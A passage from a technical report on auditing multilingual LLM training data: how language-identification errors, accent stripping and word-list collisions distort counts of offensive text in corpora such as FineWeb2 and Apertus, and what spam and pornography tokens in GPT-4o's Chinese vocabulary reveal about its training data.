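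The n-gram method also causes odd errors. Half of the text that Caswell and colleagues crawled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because runs such as *ess* and *sa* are very common in Oromo. Putting a space between every letter breaks up the runs of letters that the method relies on. In Tichý and Libovický's tests, three of four identifiers scored zero on English written like this, and the fourth scored 0.12. Text written this way to hide it from a word search will probably get the wrong label too.

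Language identifiers are weak on rare languages mainly because of their training text. Much of the available text is religious, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues warn that identifiers trained on it do poorly on other kinds of writing. Penedo and colleagues found that for 70% of the 1,868 language-and-script combinations in FineWeb2, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Abusive posts and private messages in rare languages are very different from scripture, so identifiers probably miss them more often than most other texts.

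### A rare language among a billion pages

Even a very accurate language identifier produces mostly wrong labels when a language is rare enough. Suppose a language makes up 1 in 100,000 of a billion web pages, and the identifier catches 95% of those pages but also gives the same label to 0.01% of the others. It would label about 9,500 pages correctly and about 100,000 incorrectly.

| | Pages | Labelled as the language |
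|---|---|---|
| In the language | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| In other languages | 999,990,000 | about 100,000 |

About 109,500 pages carry the label and 9,500 of them deserve it, a precision of about 9%. In general:

precision = x × r / (x × r + (1 − x) × f)

Here x is the language's share of all pages, r is the identifier's recall and f is its false positive rate, the share of other pages that it wrongly admits. Caswell and colleagues, who give this formula, used identifiers that averaged an F1 above 0.9 on test sets with similar amounts of each language. But for many of the rarer languages, only about 5% of the text they collected from the web was in the right language.

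The 0.01% false positive rate invented for the example is realistic. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured average false positive rates for GlotLID of 0.006% over 1,351 languages and 0.1% over 76 widely supported ones. In the example, those rates would give precisions of about 14% and 1%. Some languages have much higher rates than the average because errors cluster between similar languages. English pages are far more likely to be mislabelled as Nigerian Pidgin than as Thai, and the web has a great many English pages.

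Corpus builders can raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter one admits 0.001% of the other pages but catches only 60% of the true ones. Precision rises to about 38% (6,000 of 16,000), but the corpus loses 4,000 of the 10,000 true pages. A builder who wants clean training text may accept this loss, but the stricter threshold is a poor choice for someone looking for every page on a subject.

The low precision matters less to an auditor than it seems. The recall formula from the first section uses a, the share of a language's relevant documents that carry the right label, and in the example a is about 95%. The 100,000 stray pages rarely match queries in the rare language, but they are a problem for the languages they came from. Losing 50,000 pages makes little difference to a language with 500 million, but a small neighbouring language might lose most of its text.

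Audits of language labels usually measure precision, because measuring recall would require finding all the documents in a language, including those labeled as other languages.

### What audits of the labels found

The best-known audit is *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), in which 51 volunteers checked 205 corpora, each holding the text for one language in one of five public datasets. They read a random sample of 100 lines from each corpus, or every line if there were fewer, and marked lines that were in the wrong language or not language at all (such as broken characters). In the datasets of translated pairs, they also marked faulty translations. Fifteen corpora had no correct line, and in 87 fewer than half of the lines were usable.

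They found that, on average, 16% of a language's lines in mC4 were in the wrong language. Weighted by the amount of text in each language, the average was 2.3%, because text in the largest languages was almost all labelled correctly. Few people had noticed the problem because a spot check of random lines from the whole dataset would have looked fine, even though much of the text labelled Shona (spoken in Zimbabwe) was Kinyarwanda (spoken in Rwanda).

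Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately included the smallest corpora, so the 16% is not an estimate for all languages. Some volunteers could not read the language they were checking and relied on dictionaries and web searches. On a subset of one dataset, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was correct.

Some labels were misleading even when the identifier had classified the text correctly. In the web corpus OSCAR, the code *als* marked Alemannic, the dialect group that includes Swiss German. In the international standard, *als* means Tosk Albanian. An auditor who followed the standard would run Albanian queries on Alemannic text.

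In *MC²*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) checked the Uyghur text in OSCAR and in CulturaX, a corpus that combines OSCAR with mC4. They sorted documents by web address rather than reading samples, and looked at all 654 websites behind the Uyghur text in CulturaX. They found that 16% of the text labelled Uyghur in CulturaX was Kazakh or Arabic, compared with 33% in OSCAR. Sorting by website works because few sites publish in these languages, but it would mislabel pages from a site that uses several. Anyone measuring how much Uyghur text comes from state media would have to remove the Kazakh and Arabic first.

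The same check shows how a search can miss one written form of a language entirely. CulturaX contains 18 gigabytes of Kazakh in Cyrillic, and Zhang and colleagues list none in the Arabic script that Kazakhs in China use. Yet they recovered 65 megabytes of it from the text labelled Uyghur. The value of *a* for Arabic-script Kazakh in CulturaX was therefore zero, and an auditor reading the list of languages would have concluded there was nothing to search.

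Labels have improved since then. Kargaran and colleagues audited 653 of the 1,275 language-and-script combinations in their own corpus, GlotCC, by checking up to 20 pages from each. On average, 93% of the pages were in the right language, and the median was 100%. Their identifier has more than 2,000 labels, including some for broken text and for scripts it doesn't support, which it would otherwise label as a real language.

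The result probably somewhat overstates how accurate the labels are. The team checked its own corpus, mostly without native speakers, and looked for clues such as the web address or a country's flag. It left out languages it could not determine. The audit checked only whether the language was right, while Kreutzer's volunteers also rejected faulty translations. Still, the gap between the two audits is too large for these differences to explain fully.

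GlotCC is also cleaner because it discards more pages. It drops a page if at least 60% of the lines disagree with the page's label. Such filtering can also remove a lot of correctly labeled text. In earlier work, Kreutzer and colleagues re-checked the worst corpora in one dataset with a better identifier. Median precision rose from 14% to 44%, but recall fell by 77.5%.

FineWeb2 falls between these results. For each language, Penedo and colleagues listed words that are common in it and rare in others, then counted the documents with that language's label that contained none of these words. In roughly a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none. The team then used the word lists to filter only those languages.

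Slovak was one of the languages left alone. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, October 2026) described an audit of the 26.5 million Slovak documents by an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The agent could run statistics over the whole corpus but read at most 300 documents per run. It was not told which defects to look for, and for each problem it found, it had to write a rule that selects the affected documents. Three runs cost $2.21 to $2.84 each and produced seven distinct findings.

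A native speaker then labelled documents that the rules had selected, mixed with random ones and without knowing which were which. The labels supported six of the seven findings. Two of the six concerned language:

| Rule | Share of corpus | Documents judged | Judged defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 17 | 53% |
| Czech and Slovak mixed | 0.17% | 21 | 81% |
| Random documents, for comparison | – | 25 | 8% |

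"Defective" here means that a document was not Slovak or was junk. The rules select about 32,000 and 44,000 documents, with some possible overlap. Machine-generated spam made up a much larger share, 5.3% of the corpus, and other language identifiers also labeled most of it Slovak. Sampling by simple criteria found problems about as well as the agent did, and sampling documents with low confidence scores worked best.

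These figures suggest that Slovak labels in FineWeb2 are mostly right, but they don't measure how much Slovak text was given another label. Šuppa and colleagues looked only at documents labelled Slovak, and they state that they measured precision, not recall. GlotLID's bias towards Czech suggests that Slovak text labelled Czech may be the larger problem.

OpenLID-v2, the language identifier used for HPLT 3.0, had a Serbian label only for Cyrillic, although Serbian is also written in Latin script. Half of the text labelled Bosnian in the corpus turned out to be Latin-script Serbian. Fedorova and colleagues added the missing label in OpenLID-v3 and measured how much Latin-script Serbian each identifier recognised.

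| Latin-script Serbian | OpenLID-v2 | OpenLID-v3 | GlotLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts of 94 Twitter users | 0% | 31% | 24% |
| 1,060 sentences from parliament | 0% | 54% | 32% |
| 110 web texts | 0% | 50% | 4% |

The web texts are unusually hard to identify because the team chose ones that OpenLID-v2 had mislabelled. Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian are also so similar that some texts contain nothing to distinguish them. Even so, a search limited to text labelled Serbian would miss about half or more of the Serbian text in all three tests, whichever identifier the corpus builder had used.

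### Pages in more than one language

Giving each document one language label also hides text in other languages when the label is correct. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for text that mixes languages in the training data of Google's large language model PaLM. They used a tool that guesses the language of each token, and counted a document, or a fragment of one, as bilingual if it contained a long enough stretch in each of two languages. Each document or fragment was up to 2,048 tokens long.

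In a search of PaLM's training data, 1.4% of the texts were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation. Both figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only English paired with 44 other languages. Half of PaLM's training data came from social media conversations and 27% from filtered web pages, so the shares in a pure web corpus may differ.

The team read 100 of the English-French texts. Forty contained translations or passages with related meaning. In 24, unrelated passages in the two languages appeared on the same page. Another 21 cited names or book titles in the original language, and 10 contained conversations in which people switched languages. The other five were errors by the tool.

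The unrelated passages and the conversations matter most to an auditor. If an English article has a few abusive French comments below it, the page is labelled English, so French queries run only on text labelled French miss the comments, and English queries don't match them. Filters like GlotCC's may instead remove mixed pages, which Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge leaves fewer multilingual pages in their corpus. Labelling each line separately, as OSCAR's builders did, would catch many of the comments, but single lines are short and so more likely to be mislabelled.

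### What a wrong label does to a search

Suppose a language identifier labels a Slovak forum page about bicycle repair as Czech. An auditor who runs Slovak queries only on the Slovak part of the corpus will miss this page. An auditor who also runs Czech queries on the Czech part may find it through a word the two languages share, but the everyday Czech word for "bicycle", *kolo*, does not match the Slovak *bicykel*.

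A wrong label can also cause a ranked index to process a document with the wrong analyser. If a Chinese page ends up in an index that splits text only at spaces, as the Vietnamese index in ROOTS does, a whole clause can be indexed as one word. The page can then score zero for the query 自行车 ("bicycle"), even if the auditor searches that index.

In FineWeb2, the language label also determines how the builders clean the text. Penedo and colleagues split each document into words by the rules for its labelled language, or for a related one, and keep it only if it contains at least two of the labelled language's most common words. The check is partly meant to remove misclassified text. It might remove a Kinyarwanda page labelled Shona, but it would probably keep a Slovak page labelled Czech because the two languages share many short words. The builders also remove duplicates separately for each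 language, so two copies of a page with different labels can both stay in the corpus, and an auditor who finds and deletes one may leave the other.

Finally, the threshold may exclude the document from the corpus. This doesn't affect an audit of a model trained on that corpus, since the document wasn't in its training data, but it matters to an auditor who uses the corpus to judge what is on the web, or what another developer with a looser threshold might have trained on. The builders of HPLT 4.0, for example, accepted a label only when OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed. Fedorova and colleagues found that the two never agreed for the Twitter users in the Serbian test. Much informal Serbian may therefore be missing from HPLT 4.0 but present in other corpora.

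These errors add to those of the queries, as the first section's formula shows. In that section's example, 300 of the 1,000 relevant documents were not in English. Suppose the auditor now has the queries translated, the translations have a recall of 0.6, and 80% of the 300 documents carry the right label. The search then finds 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the 300, or 144 documents. It misses 60 because they have the wrong label, and another 96 that have the right label but don't match the queries. With the 630 documents that the English queries find, overall recall is 77%.

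Because the two factors multiply, perfect labels would raise the 48% only to 60%, and perfect queries would raise it only to 80%. An average label accuracy of 80% can also hide large differences between languages. Suppose 240 of the documents are in large languages whose labels are right 95% of the time, and 60 are in small languages whose labels are right 20% of the time. The average is still 80% and the search still finds 144 documents, but it finds 57% of the documents in the large languages and only 12% of those in the small ones.

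The real figures may be worse, because short, slangy or misspelled text is hard both to label and to match, so the two kinds of error tend to fall on the same documents. If the auditor measured a recall of 0.6 for the translated queries on clean, correctly labelled documents, that figure will be too high for the rest of the corpus.

### Searching without labels

The simplest remedy is to ignore the labels and run every query on the whole corpus, as exact search in ROOTS does. In the example, a becomes 1 and the search finds 180 of the 300 documents instead of 144. It also finds the French comments under an English article, which a search filtered by document label would miss even if every label were correct.

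Searching all pages regardless of their language label produces false matches, which are a particular problem for rare languages. Suppose a language has 10,000 pages in a corpus of a billion, and a query word appears on 100 of them. If the same string occurs by chance on one in a million of the other pages, as a name, a typing error or a word in another language, that adds about 1,000 hits, and only about 9% of the results are in the right language. The proportion would be far lower for a common string. An Italian query for *burro* ("butter") would also return Spanish pages that use the word to mean "donkey".

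Vocabulary overlap between closely related languages is often harmless. Tichý and Libovický compared the 10,000 most common words in each language and found that Czech and Slovak share 2,339 and Danish and Norwegian share 4,266. Many of these words mean the same thing in both languages, so a Norwegian query may turn up Danish pages that the auditor would want.

Longer queries reduce chance matches. Two words that each occur by accident on one page in a million will rarely occur together on a page in another language. But searching for a phrase or a pair of words also misses more relevant pages, so the auditor loses some of the recall gained by ignoring the labels.

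An auditor can instead use the labels to sort the results. If 900 of the 1,100 hits are labelled Spanish, reading 20 of them will usually show whether the word means something else in Spanish. Hits under an unexpected label, such as a Slovak phrase on pages labelled Czech, are worth checking more closely because they may be the mislabelled documents that an ordinary search misses.

A compromise that takes less compute is to search a language's own label together with the labels its text is often wrongly given. For Latin-script Serbian, these would include Bosnian and Croatian. Language families aren't enough to identify these labels, because Kreutzer and colleagues found that much of mC4's "Hawaiian" was Twi, an unrelated language of Ghana. A second language identifier helps find such cases. In Slovak FineWeb2, at least one of three other identifiers disagreed with the label on 3.1% of documents,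 or about 826,000, few enough to search separately. To find Slovak text mislabelled as Czech, an auditor would have to run the same comparison on the documents labelled Czech.

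## Word lists in many languages run over Apertus's training data

Auditors don't need to translate English queries if they have word lists written by speakers of each language. A Swiss group tried this on the training data of the open model Apertus. Altemir Marinas and colleagues began with a pilot on four languages, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* extended the index to 8.6 trillion of the model's 15.2 trillion tokens. The searches returned hundreds of millions of documents, but many of the matches were probably ordinary words in other languages.

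The pilot used German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb2, already filtered for Apertus. The amounts ranged from 634 gigabytes of German to 113 megabytes of Swiss German. The larger index holds 4.8 trillion tokens of English web pages selected for educational value, 3.6 trillion tokens from FineWeb2's other languages, and some code, mathematics and books. Most of the training text outside the index is English or mathematical, so the index covers most of the non-English text. Building and searching it took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the model.

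### What the index does to a word

Both indexes run on Elasticsearch, search software built on Lucene. In the larger index, the analyser removes web-page formatting, splits the text into words, lowercases them and replaces accented letters with plain ones. Queries go through the same four steps. The group used phrase queries, which require the words of a term to appear in the same order. The strictest setting requires the words to be adjacent, and looser settings allow one or two words between them.

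Stripping accents lets a search for French *vélo* ("bicycle") find the unaccented spelling *velo*, but it also creates false matches.

| Word | After stripping | Also matches |
|---|---|---|
| French *péter* ("to fart") | peter | the name Peter |
| German *töten* ("to kill") | toten | *Toten* ("the dead") |
| Spanish *año* ("year") | ano | *ano* ("anus") |
| Esperanto *piĉo* (a vulgar word) | pico | Spanish *pico* ("beak" or "peak") |

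This step doesn't catch every way of writing without accents. Germans who can't type *ö* usually write *oe*, so a search for *töten* misses *toeten*. The step also leaves Arabic and Thai letters as they are.

The pilot's analyser also applied two steps designed for English to all four languages. It dropped common English words such as "the" and "of", and it cut English endings from the remaining words. If the pilot used Elasticsearch's default list of English words to drop, it lost the French words *or* ("gold") and *but* ("goal"), because they are spelled like the English words.

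The usual English rules for removing word endings work on other languages only by chance. They reduce German *Fahrräder* ("bicycles") to *fahrrad*, the same form as the singular, because English also has an ending *-er*. They only remove the accent from the dative plural, *Fahrrädern*, so a search for the singular misses it. In Italian, they shorten *biciclette* ("bicycles") to *biciclett* but leave the singular *bicicletta* unchanged, so the two don't match.

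The description of the larger index leaves out both English steps, but its worked example still has "climat" followed by "chang", the stems of "climate change". The group may have kept the English rules or may only have reused the example.

### The lists and the counts

The group used two lists of offensive language. The first is a public collection of obscene words in 28 languages, which Google's researchers used to clean the English corpus C4. The group searched for its terms in nine languages. The second, Weaponized Words, is a dictionary of slurs and abuse that its owners share only with approved researchers, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the search. The group used 592 of its terms for English, 44 for French, 31 for German and 21 for Italian. The French, German and Italian lists are shorter than those in the pilot, which came from the same dictionary, and the group does not explain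 why.

The published counts give the number of matching documents in each language but not the number searched, which can be estimated from other figures. *Apertus* lists how many FineWeb2 documents the developers had in each of the 40 largest languages, and they kept about a third of those documents. Filipino is not among the 40, so its estimate uses the 2.35 million documents that Penedo and colleagues count in a later version of FineWeb2. For English, multiplying the group's indexing speed by the running time gives about 5.3 billion documents.

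| Language | Obscene terms | Documents matched (millions) | Documents searched, estimated (millions) | Matched as a share of searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 403 | 661.6 | 5,300 | 12% |
| Italian | 168 | 18.5 | 73 | 25% |
| French | 91 | 202.5 | 111 | 183% |
| German | 66 | 14.9 | 143 | 10% |
| Arabic | 38 | 1.7 | 19 | 9% |
| Esperanto | 37 | 3.1 | – | – |
| Thai | 31 | 0.3 | 12 | 3% |
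| Kabyle (spoken in Algeria) | 22 | 0.0001 | – | – |
| Filipino | 14 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 77% |

A match is weak evidence of abuse, even when it is in the right language. Three words, "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", account for about 252 million of the English matches. Weaponized Words matched 1.25 billion English documents, nearly a quarter of a collection chosen for its educational value. In other languages its most frequent terms include the ordinary verbs for "to die" and "to kill". The group acknowledges that deleting all the text containing such words would badly damage the model.

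Phrases are more specific, but they still bring up harmless text. The pilot searched the German index for *halt die Fresse* ("shut your trap"). The five best-scoring phrase matches were two spam pages, a joke encyclopedia, a collection of sayings and a shop selling a rock band's mug. Pages that repeat the phrase rank higher, and someone insulting another person usually writes it only once.

Most of FineWeb2 was not searched for offensive words. The eight languages searched other than English make up less than a quarter of its documents. Russian, Mandarin Chinese, Spanish and Japanese, which make up 43%, had no list in either search.

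### French insults and Spanish prepositions

The French count of 202.5 million matches is almost twice the estimated number of French documents in the index, so it cannot be a count of French documents. The terms *con* ("idiot"), *péter* ("to fart") and *bitte* (slang for "penis") account for 189.6 million of the matches. *Con* means "with" in Spanish and Italian, *péter* without its accent is the name Peter, and *bitte* is German for "please".

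The group doesn't comment on these overlaps, but it most likely ran the French list over text in several languages. In its performance figures, it labels the FineWeb2 indexes "Europe" and "Other", with no separate index for French. By the same estimate, the index holds about 208 million Spanish and Italian documents, and nearly every one longer than a few sentences would contain *con*. That is close to the French count.

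Duplicates could explain some of the excess, but not all. The Apertus developers repeated good documents up to eight times in the training data, and 68% of the documents in the main European part were these copies. If the French count included the copies, the index would hold about 350 million French documents. Even then, the three terms would have to appear in roughly half of them, which is far too many for vulgar words on pages selected for quality.

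Without the three terms, about 13 million matches remain, or 12% of the French documents. This is close to the English and German shares, but the figure is rough because some documents contain several terms and the remaining terms may also have collisions.

An auditor could drop the colliding terms but would then miss real insults. Searching only text labelled French would remove most of the false matches, though it would also miss mislabelled French. Adding a second word to a search term doesn't always help, because *sale con* is French for "dirty idiot" and Spanish for "goes out with". A safer rule would require the document to also contain a few common French words, such as *les* and *dans*.

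### Do smaller languages hold less harmful text?

These counts don't support the group's conclusion that low-resource languages, those with little text available, contain less harmful content. English has about 1,100 times as many matches as Filipino, but it also has roughly 6,800 times as many documents and a list 29 times as long. At the English rate of matches per document, the Filipino documents would produce about 97,000 matches, but the group reports 600,000 from a list of only 14 terms.

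These figures are not believable either. They would mean that three of every four Filipino documents contain obscene words, a much higher share than in English. Most of the matches are probably not in Filipino. The two most frequent terms, *bobo* and *tanga*, both mean "stupid" in Filipino, but *bobo* also means "silly" in Spanish, and *tanga* means a skimpy bikini bottom in several European languages and is also a city in Tanzania.

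The same problem is clearer in Esperanto. Esperanto is not among the 80 largest languages that Penedo and colleagues list in FineWeb2, so it has less than the 2.39 gigabytes of text listed for the smallest. A third of that is under 0.8 gigabytes. If all 3.1 million matches were in Esperanto, the average document would be about 40 words long. The most frequent term, *fik*, is also the ordinary Danish word for "got", and the index holds about 14 million Danish documents.

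Other errors lower the counts. Thai has no spaces between words, and Lucene's standard word splitter treats an unbroken run of Thai letters as one word. A Thai term would then match only where it has a space or punctuation mark on both sides, so the low share of 3% may reflect the splitter more than the content of Thai websites. Arabic writers attach "the" and "and" to the following word, which hides terms in a similar way. Arabic terms can also match harmless words. One of the three most frequent terms, فرج, is a word for the vulva, but without vowel marks it is also the word for "relief" and a man's name.

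The group chose raw counts, citing research that memorisation depends on how many times a piece of information appears in the training data, not on its share of the corpus. That is a good reason to report raw counts when studying what a model may have memorised. Comparing languages requires rates, calculated from lists that cover the same kinds of abuse and match only text in the right language. Even a good list would miss coded slang, which writers invent partly to avoid such lists.

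### Spelling without a standard

Swiss German has no standard spelling, so people write it roughly as they speak it. Standard German *Zeit* ("time") can be *Ziit* or *Zyt*. The pilot ran 53 queries on each of the German and Swiss German indexes, so Altemir Marinas and colleagues probably reused the German list for Swiss German. How much the list found there depended heavily on the type of query.

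| Query type | Documents found per term, on average |
|---|---|
| Exact word, no stemming or accent stripping | 15 |
| Whole phrase, after normalising | 21 |
| Any word of the term, after normalising | 210 |
| Fuzzy, usually allowing one or two wrong letters | 520 |

Fuzzy search found about 35 times as many documents as exact search, but its tolerance for spelling differences explains only part of the gap. The exact query works on single words and returns nothing for longer terms, which lowers its average. The fuzzy query can be set to match any one word of a longer term. If the pilot used that setting, it is fairer to compare fuzzy search with the 210 documents that contain any word of the term, and fuzzy search then found about 2.5 times as many.

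The group did not report how many of the extra documents were relevant. Changing one letter turns *Zeit* into *Ziit*, but also into the common words *seit* ("since") and *weit* ("far"). Fuzzy search also can't connect *Fahrrad* with *Velo*, the Swiss German word for a bicycle, so an auditor still needs a list from Swiss German speakers.

Fuzzy search is also slower. On the German index, a fuzzy query took 3.5 seconds on average, while a search for any word of the term took under 0.2 seconds.

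The pilot's results for the three larger languages can't be used to measure the effect of spelling. The averages for these languages are all between about 4,500 and 9,400 documents per term, although the French and German indexes cover hundreds of gigabytes of text. Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 matches by default, so the averages probably reflect that limit. The Swiss German index is so small that few terms could have reached the limit.

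### Chemical-weapons terms outside English

The group also searched for 17 terms related to chemical weapons, in English and seven other European languages. It found them in 2.96 million documents for English and about 1.5 million for the other seven combined, a third of the total. Most matches were for common chemicals with many ordinary uses, in text that probably had nothing to do with weapons. But the group reports that rare terms clearly linked to weapons also had substantial counts outside English, and concludes that developers need to curate their data in every language.

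This evidence is better than the counts of obscene words, since rare technical terms seldom double as everyday words. But it shows only that the terms appear, which they can do in a news report, a museum page or a safety regulation, and the group did not publish a check of what the documents said. Similar technical names in neighbouring languages may also have put some matches under the wrong language. Still, the finding weakens the case for filtering only English text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their list of biology terms. The search did not cover Russian or Chinese, the two largest languages in FineWeb2, so it doesn't measure how much text with these terms the multilingual data contains overall.

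### A toxicity filter for nine languages

The Apertus developers had already run filters on the text in the index. To filter out toxic text, they trained one classifier for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. Each classifier reads a multilingual embedding of the document, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns a toxicity score. The training examples covered violence and abuse as well as bias over race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. The developers then removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

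The filter removes a fixed share of a language's documents, regardless of how many are toxic. If 1% are toxic, at least four-fifths of the documents removed are harmless. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic ones stay in. The filter also makes it harder to compare filtered languages with unfiltered ones in a later search.

The toxicity filter covers nine languages, but the developers applied it to only eight in the indexed text. *Apertus* explains that they skipped the educational English pages because they considered them already filtered. The eight languages make up about 53% of the FineWeb2 documents, and the other 47% are in some 1,800 languages without a toxicity classifier.

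The developers' account is less clear for large languages outside the eight. They say they removed toxic content from their high-quality selection from FineWeb2, which covers 20 languages, but they name no classifier for 12 of them, including Russian, Japanese, Arabic and Turkish. They say they applied neither quality nor toxicity filtering to languages beyond the 20, because the amount of available text drops off quickly. That is a reasonable choice for a model meant to serve small languages, but it means the Filipino and Thai text in the index had no such cleaning, unlike the German and French text.

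The developers filter the data before training because anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safety behaviour. They acknowledge that their own safety tests do not cover all the languages in the training data.

One of those tests, LinguaSafe, covers 12 languages, of which only English and Chinese had a toxicity classifier. The larger Apertus chat model's average score across five categories of harm was between 46.6 and 48.9 in every language, where lower is better. It scored 48.8 in English and 46.6 in Bengali, which had no filter. These similar scores give no sign that unfiltered text made the model less safe in the languages without a filter. But the model was tested after further training as a chat assistant, so the scores can't isolate the filter's effect. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* also cites the model's good results on toxicity tests, but those tests are in English.

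The developers' filter for personal data covers more languages because it looks for patterns that don't depend on language: email addresses, internet addresses and IBANs (international bank account numbers). It doesn't remove names, telephone numbers or street addresses from any country, or account numbers from the many countries that don't use IBANs for domestic accounts, including the United States, India and China.

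Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026, with 17 trillion tokens of text in 1,782 combinations of language and script. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the developers reused the first version's filters for FineWeb2 and very similar ones for the new datasets. The gap in toxicity filtering therefore probably remains. The group's published index covers only the first version.

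## Chinese slang found in OpenAI's tokenizer

A word list contains only the terms its compilers know, and the Swiss group had no list for Chinese. The best evidence about Chinese slang in training data comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer. In May 2024, just after GPT-4o's release, Princeton doctoral student Tianle Cai looked at the longest Chinese entries in the tokenizer's published vocabulary. Most came from spam and pornography sites, according to the AI Incident Database.

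### How a vocabulary records its training text

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, before a model reads it. OpenAI builds the list with byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until the list reaches its planned size. In English, "in" and "g" soon merge into "ing". GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens and GPT-4o's about 200,000.

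A token's number is its place in the merge order, so tokens with low numbers are generally common strings. OpenAI does not publish its training text, but anyone can read the vocabulary to see which strings were common in the sample used to build it.

Chinese phrases show up more clearly in the tokenizer's vocabulary than English ones. The tokenizer splits text at spaces and punctuation before merging, so an English token rarely covers more than one word. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a phrase that recurs often enough can become a single token. One ten-character token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 微信公众号天天中彩票, means "WeChat official account: win the lottery every day".

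Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Problematic Tokens* why such phrases were so common. Large companies control most of the valuable text on the mainland Chinese web and block crawlers, while the openly accessible Chinese web includes hundreds of thousands of gambling and adult sites. If they are right, an English-speaking auditor who assumes that every language has the same proportion of bad pages will underestimate the proportion in Chinese.

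### What native speakers found

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, labelled the Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. They called a token polluted if it was undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. Of the tokens with more than two characters, 773 (46.6%) were polluted.

| Category | Polluted long tokens | Example |
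|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") |
| Adult content | 219 | 青青草 ("green grass") |
| Online video | 47 | 免费视频 ("free video") |
| Anomalous phrases | 34 | 给主人留下些什么吧 ("leave something for the master") |
| Unofficial online games | 14 | 传奇私服 ("Legend private server") |

Gambling and adult content make up 88% of the total. The paper's abstract gives a lower share, 23%, which matches the share of polluted tokens among all 3,920 the team labelled, apparently including two-character ones.

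The labellers were 12 native speakers: six researchers with doctorates in fields such as Chinese linguistics and sociology, and six undergraduates. Even they could not always tell what a token meant. For example, a web search shows that 青青草, which looks like a phrase about a meadow, is the name of a well-known pornographic app. In unclear cases, the labellers searched Google for the exact string in a private browser window, so that their search history would not affect the results. If at least three of the first five results were adult or gambling sites, they labelled the token accordingly. They were warned that no label was absolutely correct. For example, 在线大香蕉 ("online big banana") counted as adult content, while 大香蕉 ("big banana") alone was doubtful.

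To check other models, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the Chinese model GLM-4 on these labels to build a detector. For each token, the detector also received the titles and snippets of the first ten Google results, because the characters alone often gave too little information.

| Vocabulary | Polluted long tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (labelled by people) | 773 | 46.6% |
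| BLOOM | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2 to Qwen 3 | 48 | 1.0% |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0% |

The small counts are probably too high. The 19 tokens the detector flagged in GLM-4 include the ordinary terms for "sex life", "sexual disease" and "online game", and the names of two popular games. In BLOOM, whose vocabulary comes from the ROOTS corpus, 106 of the 118 flagged tokens were odd fragments and none concerned gambling.

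GPT-4's zero is only limited evidence that its data was clean. Llama 3 took about 100,000 of its tokens from OpenAI's tokenizer library and added 28,000 more, and the table implies that only about 104 of them all are long Chinese tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary probably has no more than that, compared with roughly 1,660 in GPT-4o's. With so few long Chinese tokens in the vocabulary, spam phrases could have been common in GPT-4's data without becoming tokens.

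### Estimating frequency from rank

Zhang and colleagues also tried to work out how much polluted text lies behind a vocabulary. They relied on Zipf's law, an observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the 2,000th most common word appears about half as often as the 1,000th. They fitted a more general form:

F(i) = C × i^s

Here F(i) is the estimated frequency of token number i, and C and s are constants. Zipf's law corresponds to s = −1. To fit C and s, the team built tokenizers from four open corpora in which they could count every token: the Pile, C4, Dolma and ROOTS. The points scattered widely, so the team fitted three lines, one near the top of the scatter, one through the middle and one near the bottom.

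A string must occur at least as often as any longer string that contains it, so 天天中彩票 can't be more common than 彩票 ("lottery").

The top and bottom lines from one corpus usually fit another corpus too. In most pairings, more than 96% of the polluted tokens had frequencies between the two lines, but only 60–69% did when the team applied lines from the other corpora to Dolma. This is a lenient test because the lines are meant to enclose nearly all tokens.

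A stricter test used the multilingual corpus mC4. The team built a tokenizer from a sample of its English and Chinese text, let the detector pick out the polluted tokens and estimated each one's frequency from the middle line. They then multiplied each frequency by the token's length in bytes:

polluted share = Σ F × length (polluted tokens) / Σ F × length (all Chinese tokens)

The estimate was 3.13%, and a direct count gave 2.14%. That is close enough to distinguish a corpus with 2% spam from one with 20%, but the estimates for individual categories were less reliable.

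These percentages measure text, not pages. One Chinese news page in mC4 had mostly normal content, but its top and bottom were full of spam, with the name of one gambling game appearing 67 times. A filter that judged the page by its main article would keep the whole page.

### How far to trust the estimate for GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues used the rank of one GPT-4o token, the name of an adult film performer, to estimate that the name makes up 0.000085% of the model's Chinese training data. They then measured the name's share of the text on Common Crawl pages that mention it, and concluded that such pages make up about 0.5% of the Chinese data. This implies that the name accounts for about one character in 6,000 on those pages. If the pages OpenAI used mentioned the name twice as often, the estimate would halve.

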